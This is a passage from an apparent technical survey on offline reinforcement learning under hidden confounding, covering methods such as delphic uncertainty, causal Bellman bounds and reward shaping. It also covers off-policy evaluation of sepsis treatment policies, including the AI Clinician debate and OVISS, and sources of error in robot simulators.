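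Long sequences of decisions make the ranges much wider, because a factor of 1.5 at each of ten decisions can compound to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes applications to intensive care for sepsis and to a sequential trial of treatments for autistic children. When the confounder influenced only one decision, the comparison of policies remained valid for values of $\Gamma$ above 5. When it could influence every decision, the bounds became uninformative at a $\Gamma$ of around 1.5.

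### Penalizing disagreement between possible worlds

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) tries to avoid choosing $\Gamma$ by hand. Its method builds several models of the hidden factor that could each have produced the same records. The paper calls these models *compatible worlds*, and calls the variance of an action's value across them the action's *delphic uncertainty*.

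In the two-treatment example, the records fit the true world, where the value of the strong treatment is 0.417. They also fit a world with no hidden factor, where the doctors chose at random, the recorded rates of 1/4 and 1/3 are the true ones, and the value of the strong treatment is 0.25. More records cannot reduce this difference, because both worlds would produce the same records.

In practice, each world is a set of neural networks that infers a hidden variable from a patient's whole trajectory and uses it to predict the recorded decisions and returns. Pace and colleagues trained ten worlds for a simulation and fifteen for hospital data, and varied the number and spread of the hidden variables. They then subtracted a penalty from the training target of CQL:

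$$\text{target}'(s,a) = \text{target}(s,a) - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_w\big(Q_w^\pi(s,a)\big)$$

The penalty is useful if the action that wrongly looks best is also the one whose value varies most between worlds. In the example, the mild treatment wrongly looks best, but its value varies less than the strong treatment's. With equal weight on the two worlds, the variance is 0.0008 for the mild treatment and 0.0069 for the strong one, so the penalty pushes the learner further towards the mild treatment.

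In a sepsis simulation, Pace and colleagues hid whether each patient had diabetes. The uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, which were the only treatment whose effect the hidden diabetes confounded. They also used records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays. There they removed variables such as age and diagnosis from the training data but kept them for the evaluation, which estimated each policy's value off-policy. Some of the results were:

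| Variables removed | $\Gamma$ | Imitation | CQL | Delphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The 95% intervals extend about one point either side of each estimate. The Delphic method had a clear lead under strong confounding but not under weak confounding. Under the strongest confounding, CQL did no better than imitation. Six clinicians also favoured the Delphic policy in a blind comparison of the policies' actions on simulated patients.

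These scores correct for the variables that Pace and colleagues removed, but not for anything the hospital never recorded. The method's main assumption is that the trained worlds are varied enough to include one close to the truth. Networks with similar designs may all make the same errors. Pace and colleagues say that how best to choose the set of worlds remains an open question.

### Planning for the worst case

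Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the worst-case limits to sequences of decisions. Their *causal Bellman equation* gives a lower bound on the best achievable value:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\Big[\tilde R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big] + \big(1 - P(a \mid s)\big)\Big[r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

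Here $P(a \mid s)$ is how often the behaviour policy chose $a$ in state $s$, and $\tilde R$ and $\tilde P$ are the reward and transition probabilities in the records. The first bracket is the usual Bellman equation. The second covers cases where the behaviour policy chose another action, and assumes that $a$ would then have earned the lowest possible reward and led to the worst next state. With a single decision, the formula gives the same 0.083 and 0.222 as before.

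The equation works without a proxy, an instrument or a value for $\Gamma$, but it requires a known range for the rewards. It also assumes that the environment draws a new hidden factor at every step, which is false for a lasting condition such as diabetes.

The Causal-DQN algorithm applies the bound to the deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Each recorded step updates the value estimates for every action. The recorded action gets the usual target, while the target for each other action is the lowest reward plus the discounted value of the worst next state in a random sample.

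Li and colleagues tested Causal-DQN on twelve Atari games with part of the screen masked. An expert program, the demonstrator, saw the full screen and generated the data, while the learners saw only the masked version. In Pong, the mask hid the opponent. The demonstrator aimed for the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked better in the data than they were. Causal-DQN learned to aim for the corners instead and won.

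| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, own practice | DQN, demonstrator's data | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 288.8 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,412.4 | 237.2 | 281.6 | 980.0 |
| Mean of 12 games, normalized | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

In the last row, 0 is the level of random play and 1 is the demonstrator's level. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games, even though it saw less of the screen. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may have relied on irrelevant parts of the picture. At least in Pong, they had also chosen masks that hid features the demonstrator used but a good policy did not need.

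It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from handling confounding. The main comparison includes no imitation learner and no conservative offline method such as CQL. Even without confounding, ordinary DQN overestimates the value of untried actions, and Causal-DQN's update happens to lower those estimates. Li and colleagues stopped training at one million steps, although they report that DQN usually starts to learn from its own practice after about three million. Causal-DQN also collected new data from the demonstrator during training, which a hospital with a fixed archive could not do. The theory does not strictly cover these games, because the opponent in Pong does not jump to a random new position at every step.

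### Using confounded records as hints

If the agent can practise after studying the records, it does not have to trust them completely. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use confounded records only to guide an agent that then learns online. They add a bonus to each reward:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a rough estimate of how promising a state is. The agent gains by moving to a more promising state and loses by moving away from one. Over a whole run, the bonuses cancel except for $-\phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the run began. The best policy therefore stays the best even if $\phi$ is badly wrong, though wrong hints can slow down learning.

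Juliani and colleagues use an upper bound on the value of each state for $\phi$. They compute it with the same kind of equation, but use the highest reward and best next state instead of the lowest and worst. The theory requires every action to have some chance of appearing in every state. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), an earlier version for small discrete problems, required the same. Because the torques are continuous, they have to approximate several parts of the equation, so the result may not be a true upper bound. An error in the bound matters less here than it would for an offline learner, because the bonuses still cancel.

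The experiments used 18 versions of simulated robot tasks, each with some sensor readings removed. The policies that collected the old data had access to those readings, but the new agent did not. All the agents used SAC, and one had a recurrent network, which can retain information from earlier observations.

| Task and missing readings | SAC alone | SAC with CQL hints | SAC with memory | SAC with causal hints |
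|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Hopper, torso and all joint angles | 304 | 557 | 460 | 305 |
| HalfCheetah, front tip angle | 2,013 | 2,039 | 7,957 | 2,055 |
| Walker2D, forward velocity | 3,640 | 3,766 | 1,105 | 4,295 |
| Mean of 18, relative to SAC alone | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Median of 18, relative to SAC alone | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.09 |

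The causal hints helped by only 9% in the typical case, and results varied a lot between the five runs of each task. On Hopper without the thigh angle, the standard deviation was 1,123 for SAC alone and 836 with the causal hints. Hints from CQL, which ignores confounding, usually made results worse. Memory had the higher mean because it did three to nine times as well as SAC alone on four versions, but it failed on most of the harder robots.

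Neither SAC alone nor SAC with memory used the old data, so confounding could not have affected them. Their difficulty was partial observability, and an agent with memory can sometimes make up for a missing sensor, for example by calculating velocity from two successive positions. Memory helps an offline learner less. Pace and colleagues point out that policies that use the patient's history are just as prone to confounding when they learn from records.

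All these agents were also trained by trial and error for one to three million steps, which limits the approach to simulators and systems where mistakes have minor consequences.

### Combining records from several places

When a hospital uses another hospital's records, differences between the two add another problem. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) combine datasets that each match the new setting in one respect.

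In an invented example without confounding, a new clinic must choose between a strong and a mild treatment before it knows whether a patient has kidney disease. At clinic 1, which uses the same treatments, the strong one works for 80% of patients without kidney disease and 30% of those with it, and the mild one works for 60% and 50%. Only 20% of clinic 1's patients have kidney disease, so the strong treatment has the higher overall success rate there, at 70% against 58%. Clinic 2 uses different drugs but has the same kind of patients as the new clinic, and 60% of them have kidney disease. Applying clinic 1's success rates to clinic 2's mix of patients gives 50% for the strong treatment and 54% for the mild one. The new clinic should therefore use the mild treatment, a conclusion that neither dataset would support alone.

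If the doctors also acted on unrecorded reasons, the success rates from clinic 1 may be wrong. Liao and colleagues correct them with instruments, proxies and *negative controls*. A negative control is a variable that the hidden factor may affect but the treatment cannot, so any apparent effect of the treatment on it is a sign of confounding. Liao and colleagues then choose the policy with the best worst-case result, allowing for sampling error. For one-step decisions and simple linear models, they prove that the chosen policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of records.

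To use the method, the user must know which parts of the system are the same in which places. In the example, the user has to be sure that, for patients with the same kidney status, each treatment works as well in the new clinic as in clinic 1, and records from clinic 1 cannot establish this. The algorithm for sequences of decisions also assumes Gaussian randomness in how the state changes. Liao and colleagues support the theory with numerical experiments rather than a real deployment.

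### Would recording more variables solve the problem?

One response is to record whatever the doctors were looking at. If the records include every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome, a learner can compare treatments among patients for whom those factors are the same, then average the results over all patients. In the hospital experiment by Pace and colleagues, CQL's score rose from 59.3 with 14 variables missing to 68.2 with none missing, which suggests that recording them is worthwhile.

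In the two-treatment example, however, recording $z$ alone would not help, because every frail patient received the strong treatment and every robust patient the mild one. The confounder would no longer be hidden, but the learner would have a coverage problem instead. It would have no data on how robust patients do on the strong treatment, so that treatment's true rate could still be anywhere from 0.083 to 0.75.

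Recording $z$ does help if the doctors sometimes depart from their rule. Suppose they do so for 5% of patients, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Among 30,000 patients, 1,000 robust ones would then receive the strong treatment and 500 frail ones the mild treatment. Without $z$, the mild treatment would still look better in the records, with a success rate of 0.33 against 0.27. With $z$, a learner could estimate all four success rates and recover the true averages of 5/12 for the strong treatment and 5/18 for the mild one.

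These requirements partly conflict. The better the recorded variables explain each decision, the fewer cases there are in which similar patients received different treatments. If a hospital recorded everything its doctors considered, and the doctors always followed the same rule, it would have no such cases.

Adjusting for extra variables can also give misleading results. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who had the same blood pressure after taking it hides the benefit. Sometimes the missing information is already in the recorded data. Linial and colleagues built a dataset in which the behaviour policy chose each action from its last three observations. A learner that uses only the latest observation faces a hidden confounder, even though the earlier ones are in the preceding records. Correcting for it requires knowing how the old policy made its decisions,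 but not a new sensor.

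## Judging a treatment policy from hospital records

A hospital that learns a treatment policy from its records also has to judge the policy from records before using it on patients. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well the policy would work from the outcomes of patients whose doctors chose their treatment. Much of the medical work on this problem concerns sepsis, an infection so severe that it causes life-threatening organ damage. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors to maintain blood pressure, but decades of research have not settled how much of each a given patient needs. Doctors must make that choice every few hours, but the most important outcome, survival, is known only at the end.

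### Three ways to estimate a policy's value

In a hypothetical hospital, doctors decided once for each of 1,000 sepsis patients whether to give a drug. They gave it mostly to severe cases. The new policy would give it to everyone.

| Patients | Number | Received the drug | Survivors among those who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 100 | 90 |
| Severe | 500 | 400 | 240 |

On the drug, 90% of mild patients and 60% of severe patients survive, so the policy's true value is a 75% survival rate. The raw survival rate among patients who received the drug is only 66%, because four in five of them were severe.

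*Importance sampling* weights each patient by the probability of their treatment under the new policy divided by its probability under the doctors' policy. A mild patient on the drug counts 1/0.2 = 5 times and a severe one 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, while patients who did not get the drug count zero times. The estimate is $(5 \times 90 + 1.25 \times 240)/1000 = 0.75$. For this to work, doctors must have had some chance of choosing each treatment that the new policy would choose. The analyst must also estimate that chance, because hospitals record only the choices.

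*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) trains a network to satisfy the Bellman equation for the new policy, with $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$ as the target. It then averages the network's values over the patients' starting states, without using importance weights. With only one decision, the network is a model that predicts survival from severity and treatment. Its predictions must be accurate for the actions the new policy would choose, even if the records contain few examples of them. If it predicts a survival rate of 0.70 for everyone on the drug, the estimate is 0.70.

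The *doubly robust* estimator starts from such a model and uses the weights to correct it. Working backwards from the last decision, it computes

$$\hat V_t = \hat Q(s_t, \pi(s_t)) + \rho_t\big[r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the weight for decision $t$ alone. The faulty model expects 70 survivors among the 100 mild patients on the drug, but there were 90. It expects 280 among the 400 severe patients, but there were 240. The corrected estimate is $0.70 + (5 \times 20 - 1.25 \times 40)/1000 = 0.75$. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors average out to zero and the estimate is again 0.75. So the estimator needs either a correct model or correct weights. With the faulty model and an analyst who wrongly believes that doctors treated half of each group, the estimate is 0.66.

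Hidden confounding biases all three methods. If nobody had recorded severity, importance sampling, FQE and the doubly robust estimator would all give the raw rate of 0.66, which is off by nine percentage points. Agreement among them therefore does not rule out hidden confounding.

### Ten decisions, ten patients

For a series of decisions, importance sampling multiplies the weights from each decision. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions, always picks a single treatment, and doctors made the same choice half the time at each decision. The chance that a patient's whole treatment matches the policy is $0.5^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Out of 10,000 patients, about ten would match, each with a weight of 1,024, and the rest would have a weight of zero.

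The ordinary average can then give impossible answers. If 12 patients happen to match and 10 of them survive, the estimated survival rate is $10 \times 1024/10000$, or 102%. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients. With $G_i$ for patient $i$'s return,

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

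where $\pi_b$ is the doctors' policy. This gives 10/12, or 83%, which is at least possible. But the weighted version is biased in small samples. If only one patient matched, the estimate would be 0% or 100%, depending on whether that patient survived. Even with ten matching patients and a true survival rate of 80%, the 95% interval would extend about 25 points either way.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) reports an *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, with each estimate. It equals ten if ten patients match and have equal weights. If doctors had agreed with the policy 90% of the time, about 3,500 of the 10,000 patients would match, but a policy that close to current practice has less room to improve on it.

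### The AI Clinician

Most later work on sepsis follows the design of the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from one hospital in Boston, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other US hospitals. Each patient's data consisted of 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatments, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis.

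A clustering algorithm assigned each four-hour block to one of 750 states. Each action combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 actions. Survival earned a reward of 100 and death −100. Komorowski and colleagues counted how often each action led from one state to another and solved the resulting Markov decision process. They repeated this with 500 different clusterings, then used weighted importance sampling on held-out MIMIC-III patients to pick the policy with the highest lower confidence limit.

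In the test hospitals, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the difference grew. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the policy's choices were reliably better on average than the doctors', and called for prospective trials.

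The estimated benefit is very large. Without discounting, a value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 22% and a value of 84.5 to about 8%. According to the paper, all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed.

Comparing the doses patients received with the doses the policy recommended gives weaker evidence than it seems to. When a recovering patient needs no vasopressor and the policy recommends none, the difference is zero. Large doses, which allow large differences, go mainly to the sickest patients. Mortality could therefore rise with the difference even if the policy's advice had no merit.

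### The critics and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the original paper, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors for most of the 500 clusterings. They attributed this odd result to the evaluation method and to a model dominated by healthier patients.

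Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that when weighted importance sampling scores a no-drug policy, it discards every patient who received a drug, so the score reflects only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician does not benefit from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

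The reply shows that the policy's score didn't come simply from withholding treatment. But with good coverage and accurate weights, the few very ill patients who went without drugs would have been weighted heavily, and the no-drug policy would have scored badly. Either there were too few such patients or the 750 states didn't separate them from healthier ones. Either problem would also affect the AI Clinician's estimate.

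Jeter and colleagues also argued that a policy can score well by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases. If such a patient dies, the death counts against the doctors but not against the policy. Komorowski and colleagues answered that when the policy and the doctors disagree, little can be inferred about either. That is true, but the score of 84.5 therefore depends on the patients for whom the policy and the doctors agreed.

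The original code was not yet public, so Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the method using 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, 40% of whom died. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version of the policy recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one example proves little. The patient's doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours with little change in the vasopressor dose, so Komorowski and colleagues suspected an external reason. This is a fair defence of the AI Clinician, but in making it they also concede that doctors act on reasons that may be missing from the data.

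To show that the model fitted the data, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Mortality was 22.47% in the simulation and 22.5% in reality. A table of transition frequencies will almost automatically reproduce the average outcome of the policy that generated the data, so this match is weak evidence that the model is accurate. The simulation did not test the model's predictions for a policy that makes different choices.

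They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That gives some protection against recommending actions with no data behind them, but it is not enough to evaluate a whole course of treatment. If doctors follow the recommendation 5% of the time at each of two successive decisions, only 1 patient in 400 receives the recommended treatment both times.

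In 2019, Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, Celi and Faisal of the AI Clinician team, published "Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare". Sun and Tang cite it for the rule that a learned policy shouldn't extrapolate to state-action combinations missing from the data. In their reply to Jeter, Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device. So neither side wanted to use it on patients yet, and they disagreed about how much to trust the retrospective score.

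### How long should a time step be?

Jeter also objected to the four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, and then recover on a vasopressor, within four hours. The summary of the block may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and an algorithm could learn that patients with normal pressure need the drug. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse, but defended it as a compromise between capturing rapid changes and having enough data.

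Shorter steps make evaluation harder, because the policy and the doctors have more chances to disagree. An 80-hour record contains 10 steps of eight hours or 80 steps of one hour. Sun and Tang compared four step lengths on the same 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. They trained policies with batch-constrained Q-learning and converted each policy's actions to the step length of the test data. They chose a policy separately for each combination of step lengths. They scored survival as 100 and death as 0, and the doctors scored 94.1 on this scale.

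| Steps in test data | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 | 26–50 |
| 2 hours | 93.5 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 45–81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 144–163 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 306–341 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the best and most stable, but the evidence is weak. The effective sample was less than 2% of the roughly 2,750 test stays with one-hour steps and about 12% with eight-hour steps. The four-hour policy has the highest estimate in the first row and the lowest in the second, and its effective sample is the smallest in both rows. Even in the first row, the 95% intervals for the best and worst policies overlap (94.0 to 99.4 and 91.6 to 96.4).

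Among the candidate policies, estimated values were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small, and fell as it grew. Picking the policy with the highest estimate would therefore tend to select one with very few patient records to test it against. Sun and Tang guarded against this by requiring a minimum effective sample size, which they had to set by hand.

### When to start vasopressin

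The Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock (OVISS) study by Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) examined the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin for patients with septic shock, who usually receive another vasopressor, norepinephrine, first. In *ABC’S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) use OVISS to show clinicians how to assess such studies.

OVISS included more than 14,000 patients and checked the learned policy on three independent datasets. Off-policy evaluation gave an odds ratio for death of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) under the policy compared with actual care, which would lower a mortality rate of 40% to about 35%. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the policy favoured starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 μg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 in practice.

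Murray and colleagues report an *E-value* of 1.46 for this result. The E-value measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole effect. For a risk ratio $R$ above 1, it is

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio is roughly the risk ratio, so the risk ratio here is about $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$. Inverting this gives $R = 1.11$, and the formula gives $1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times 0.11} = 1.46$. An unrecorded factor that made patients 1.46 times as likely to miss the recommended timing and 1.46 times as likely to die could therefore account for the entire estimated benefit. At the upper end of the interval, 0.91, the same calculation gives 1.27, so an even weaker confounder could make the result compatible with no benefit.

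The E-value does not show that such a factor exists. But Murray and colleagues list several important influences that the data did not capture, including antibiotics, culture results and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. A team that gives the right antibiotics promptly may well start vasopressin early too. Checking the policy at other hospitals would not reveal this problem if good teams everywhere do both.

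Murray and colleagues also question the reward, which gave −20 for a death and +1 for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose, so twenty reductions would cancel out a death before discounting. They also consider the simple rules OVISS used for comparison too weak. One rule was to start vasopressin 12 hours after the onset of shock, and another was to start it once norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 μg/kg/min, although some doctors add it at 0.25 to 0.5.

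Randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. The ratio of 0.9 implied by OVISS lies inside that interval, so it is consistent with the trials. But the trials provide little support for it, because the interval also includes 1, which means no effect, and the trials did not test the policy's timing.

### Patients whose treatment doctors had stopped

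When a patient is not going to recover, doctors may switch to comfort care and withdraw vasopressors. The records then show a very ill patient, a falling dose and a death, but no label showing that the goal of treatment had changed. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, call this the *palliative confounder*. They cite a review in which the share of patients who died in intensive care after doctors had withdrawn life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0 to 84%.

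Ren and Liao trained two policies on MIMIC-III. MedDT uses the patient's measurements and earlier treatments to imitate the doctors' doses. HCT-RL, which they designed, ignores earlier treatments and combines imitation with conservative Q-learning. They then varied each patient's lactate, a blood marker that rises in shock, across 15 levels from low to very high and left everything else unchanged. Guidelines call for more treatment as lactate rises.

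| Test | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in predicting doctors' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Value estimated by FQE | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| Change in treatment as lactate rose | down about 15%, then a partial recovery | up about 10% |

MedDT did better on both standard measures but recommended less treatment at lactate levels where patients need more. The gap in fitted Q evaluation (FQE) is small, at 1.9 points with a spread of about one point for each policy, but FQE still did not reveal the problem.

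Confounding by palliative care is a plausible but unproven explanation. Without labels for comfort care, Ren and Liao could not check whether MedDT behaves normally when trained only on patients whose doctors were still trying to save them. The lactate results come from one training run of each policy. Changing lactate alone may also create combinations of measurements that real patients rarely have.

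Withdrawal of treatment could bias a policy that learns from outcomes toward higher vasopressor doses. When doctors stop treating a patient who then dies, the records show a low dose followed by a death. Low doses therefore look more dangerous than they are, and a policy that gives more vasopressor looks better. The AI Clinician does recommend more than doctors gave, but it is unclear how much of its score, if any, comes from this bias.

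The same confounder affects studies that score a policy by its agreement with doctors. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) reports that a modified version of implicit Q-learning agreed with doctors on 86% of the final decisions for MIMIC-III patients, compared with 75% for the standard version. Wanjari interprets agreement on patients who died as a sign that the policy recognized a crisis. If some of those decisions were withdrawals of care, agreeing with them means the policy would withdraw care too. Wanjari's other main measure is how much better the policy's actions are than the doctors' according to the policy's own value estimates, so any action those estimates overrate would also score well.

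Ren and Liao then applied both policies, without retraining, to MIMIC-IV, a newer dataset from the same hospital. MedDT gave less vasopressor when low blood pressure came with a fast heart rate and high lactate than when it occurred alone. Ren and Liao note that Nauka and colleagues also reported difficulties in 2025 when applying models trained in intensive care to sepsis patients in emergency care.

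### From estimates to trials

Trials are still needed, even with more elaborate estimators. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy in which a language model proposes eight treatments similar to those doctors choose, and a separate critic picks one. On 500 held-out MIMIC-III patients, the policy's doubly robust value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' estimated value (interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fitted Q evaluation (FQE) gave a consistent result.

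Survival is scored as 1 and death as −1, so preventing a death adds at most 2. A gain of 0.214 therefore implies about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where only 15 per 100 died. Better doses of fluids and vasopressors seem unlikely to prevent about 70% of those deaths.

Pei and colleagues consider agreement between the two estimators more informative than either estimate alone, because extreme weights distort one and extrapolation distorts the other. But they used the same FQE networks in both calculations, and unrecorded severity would bias both estimates in the same direction, as in the example with 1,000 patients.

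None of the sepsis studies described above let a learned policy influence the care of real patients. Murray and colleagues note that OVISS, like most AI tools in critical care, has not reached that stage. The AI Clinician's developers planned to trial it in UK hospitals, according to *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical care physicians received AI advice on sepsis cases, and expert ratings determined which treatments counted as optimal. Such a study can show whether advice changes doctors' choices, but it cannot show whether more patients survive.

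A randomized trial called VASSPR is testing when to start vasopressin, though not with a learned policy. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock trial* describes two strategies for hospitals, which start the drug when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Doctors can depart from the assigned strategy for individual patients. The OVISS policy's median of 0.20 lies between the two thresholds, so the trial can show whether starting early helps on average, but not whether choosing the time for each patient, as the OVISS policy does, is better than using a fixed threshold.

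Testing the OVISS policy directly would require a trial that randomly assigns patients to the policy or to usual care. If 40% of patients die under usual care, a trial with about 1,500 patients per group would have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 0.81. The total, about 3,000 patients, is roughly a fifth of the number whose records OVISS used.

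## How simulators differ from reality

A simulator can provide trials that are missing from the recorded data, but the results carry over only if the real system responds in roughly the same way. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) distinguish the reality gap, which is any difference between the simulated and real environments, from the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference in a policy's performance between them. A reality gap need not cause a sim-to-real gap. For example, if a simulator gets the colour of the floor wrong, the error won't affect how well a robot without a camera walks.

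### Four kinds of error and how to find them

A simulator can have the right equations and the wrong numbers in them. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to push crates in a simulator whose friction is too low. On the real floor it pushes too gently, and the crates stop short. HalfCheetah with doubled gravity is another case of a wrong parameter. To check for one, an engineer can record a real push, feed the same motor commands into the simulator from the same starting position, and compare the two paths:

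$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\|^2$$

Aljalbout and colleagues call this the *offline replay error*. If a new friction value reduces the error to about the level of the measurement noise, including on pushes the engineer did not use to choose the value, the old value was probably the problem. Small errors build up over a long replay, so it helps to restart the simulator from the recorded state every few steps.

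Sometimes the simulator lacks a whole mechanism. A motor's maximum torque depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under heavy load and varies with temperature and age. Few simulators model the battery, so a robot that jumps a gap in simulation may fall short when its battery is half empty. No value for mass or friction will reproduce this pattern. Plotting the remaining replay error against battery charge, temperature and time since the last repair can reveal the missing mechanism. Another sign is that the best-fitting parameters change from one recording to the next, or end up at the edge of their plausible range, because they are compensating for what the simulator leaves out.

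Simulated observations can differ from real ones even if the physics is right. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to each sensor reading, but a real depth camera is less accurate at a distance and loses data at the edges of objects. Recording a still scene for a few minutes shows how large the real errors are and whether successive errors are correlated. Camera images are harder to simulate accurately because of lens flare and distortion from the shutter. An engineer can check whether such differences affect the policy by comparing the actions it chooses when shown a photograph and a simulated image of the same scene. Aljalbout and colleagues report that depth images and point clouds usually transfer better than colour images.

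The observation may also omit something that affects the outcome. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that observes the same state on snow and on dry ground but moves differently because the friction differs. In recorded data, a hidden variable like this can produce two separate clusters of outcomes for the same observation and action. Realistic rendering does not solve this problem. Lin and Sun point out that the driving simulator CARLA renders detailed scenes but models variation in tyre friction poorly, which makes policies unstable on slippery roads.

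The remaining mismatch is in how actions are carried out. A simulated motor usually delivers the commanded torque at once, while a real one responds late, rounds the command and may not respond to very small commands. A robot running at 2 metres per second with a delay of 0.05 seconds travels 10 centimetres before its command takes effect. With a delay, the state must also include commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect, because they influence what happens next. The NeoRL-2 benchmark includes tasks with such delays. An engineer can measure a delay by sending a sudden command and timing the joint's response, and can find the smallest command that moves the motor by raising the command slowly.

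### What a small error can cost

A tiny error in the transition probabilities can have a large effect if the agent encounters it thousands of times. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how much such errors can distort the estimated value of a policy. The error is measured by *total variation*, the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any set of next states. For the unstable patient whose chance of recovery was 0.6 in reality and 0.9 in the simulator, the total variation is 0.3.

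Suppose that the total variation is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, and that the simulator has the right rewards, all between 0 and 1. Let $V(s)$ be the real value of following a fixed policy from state $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ its value in the simulator. Both lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other cancels the rewards:

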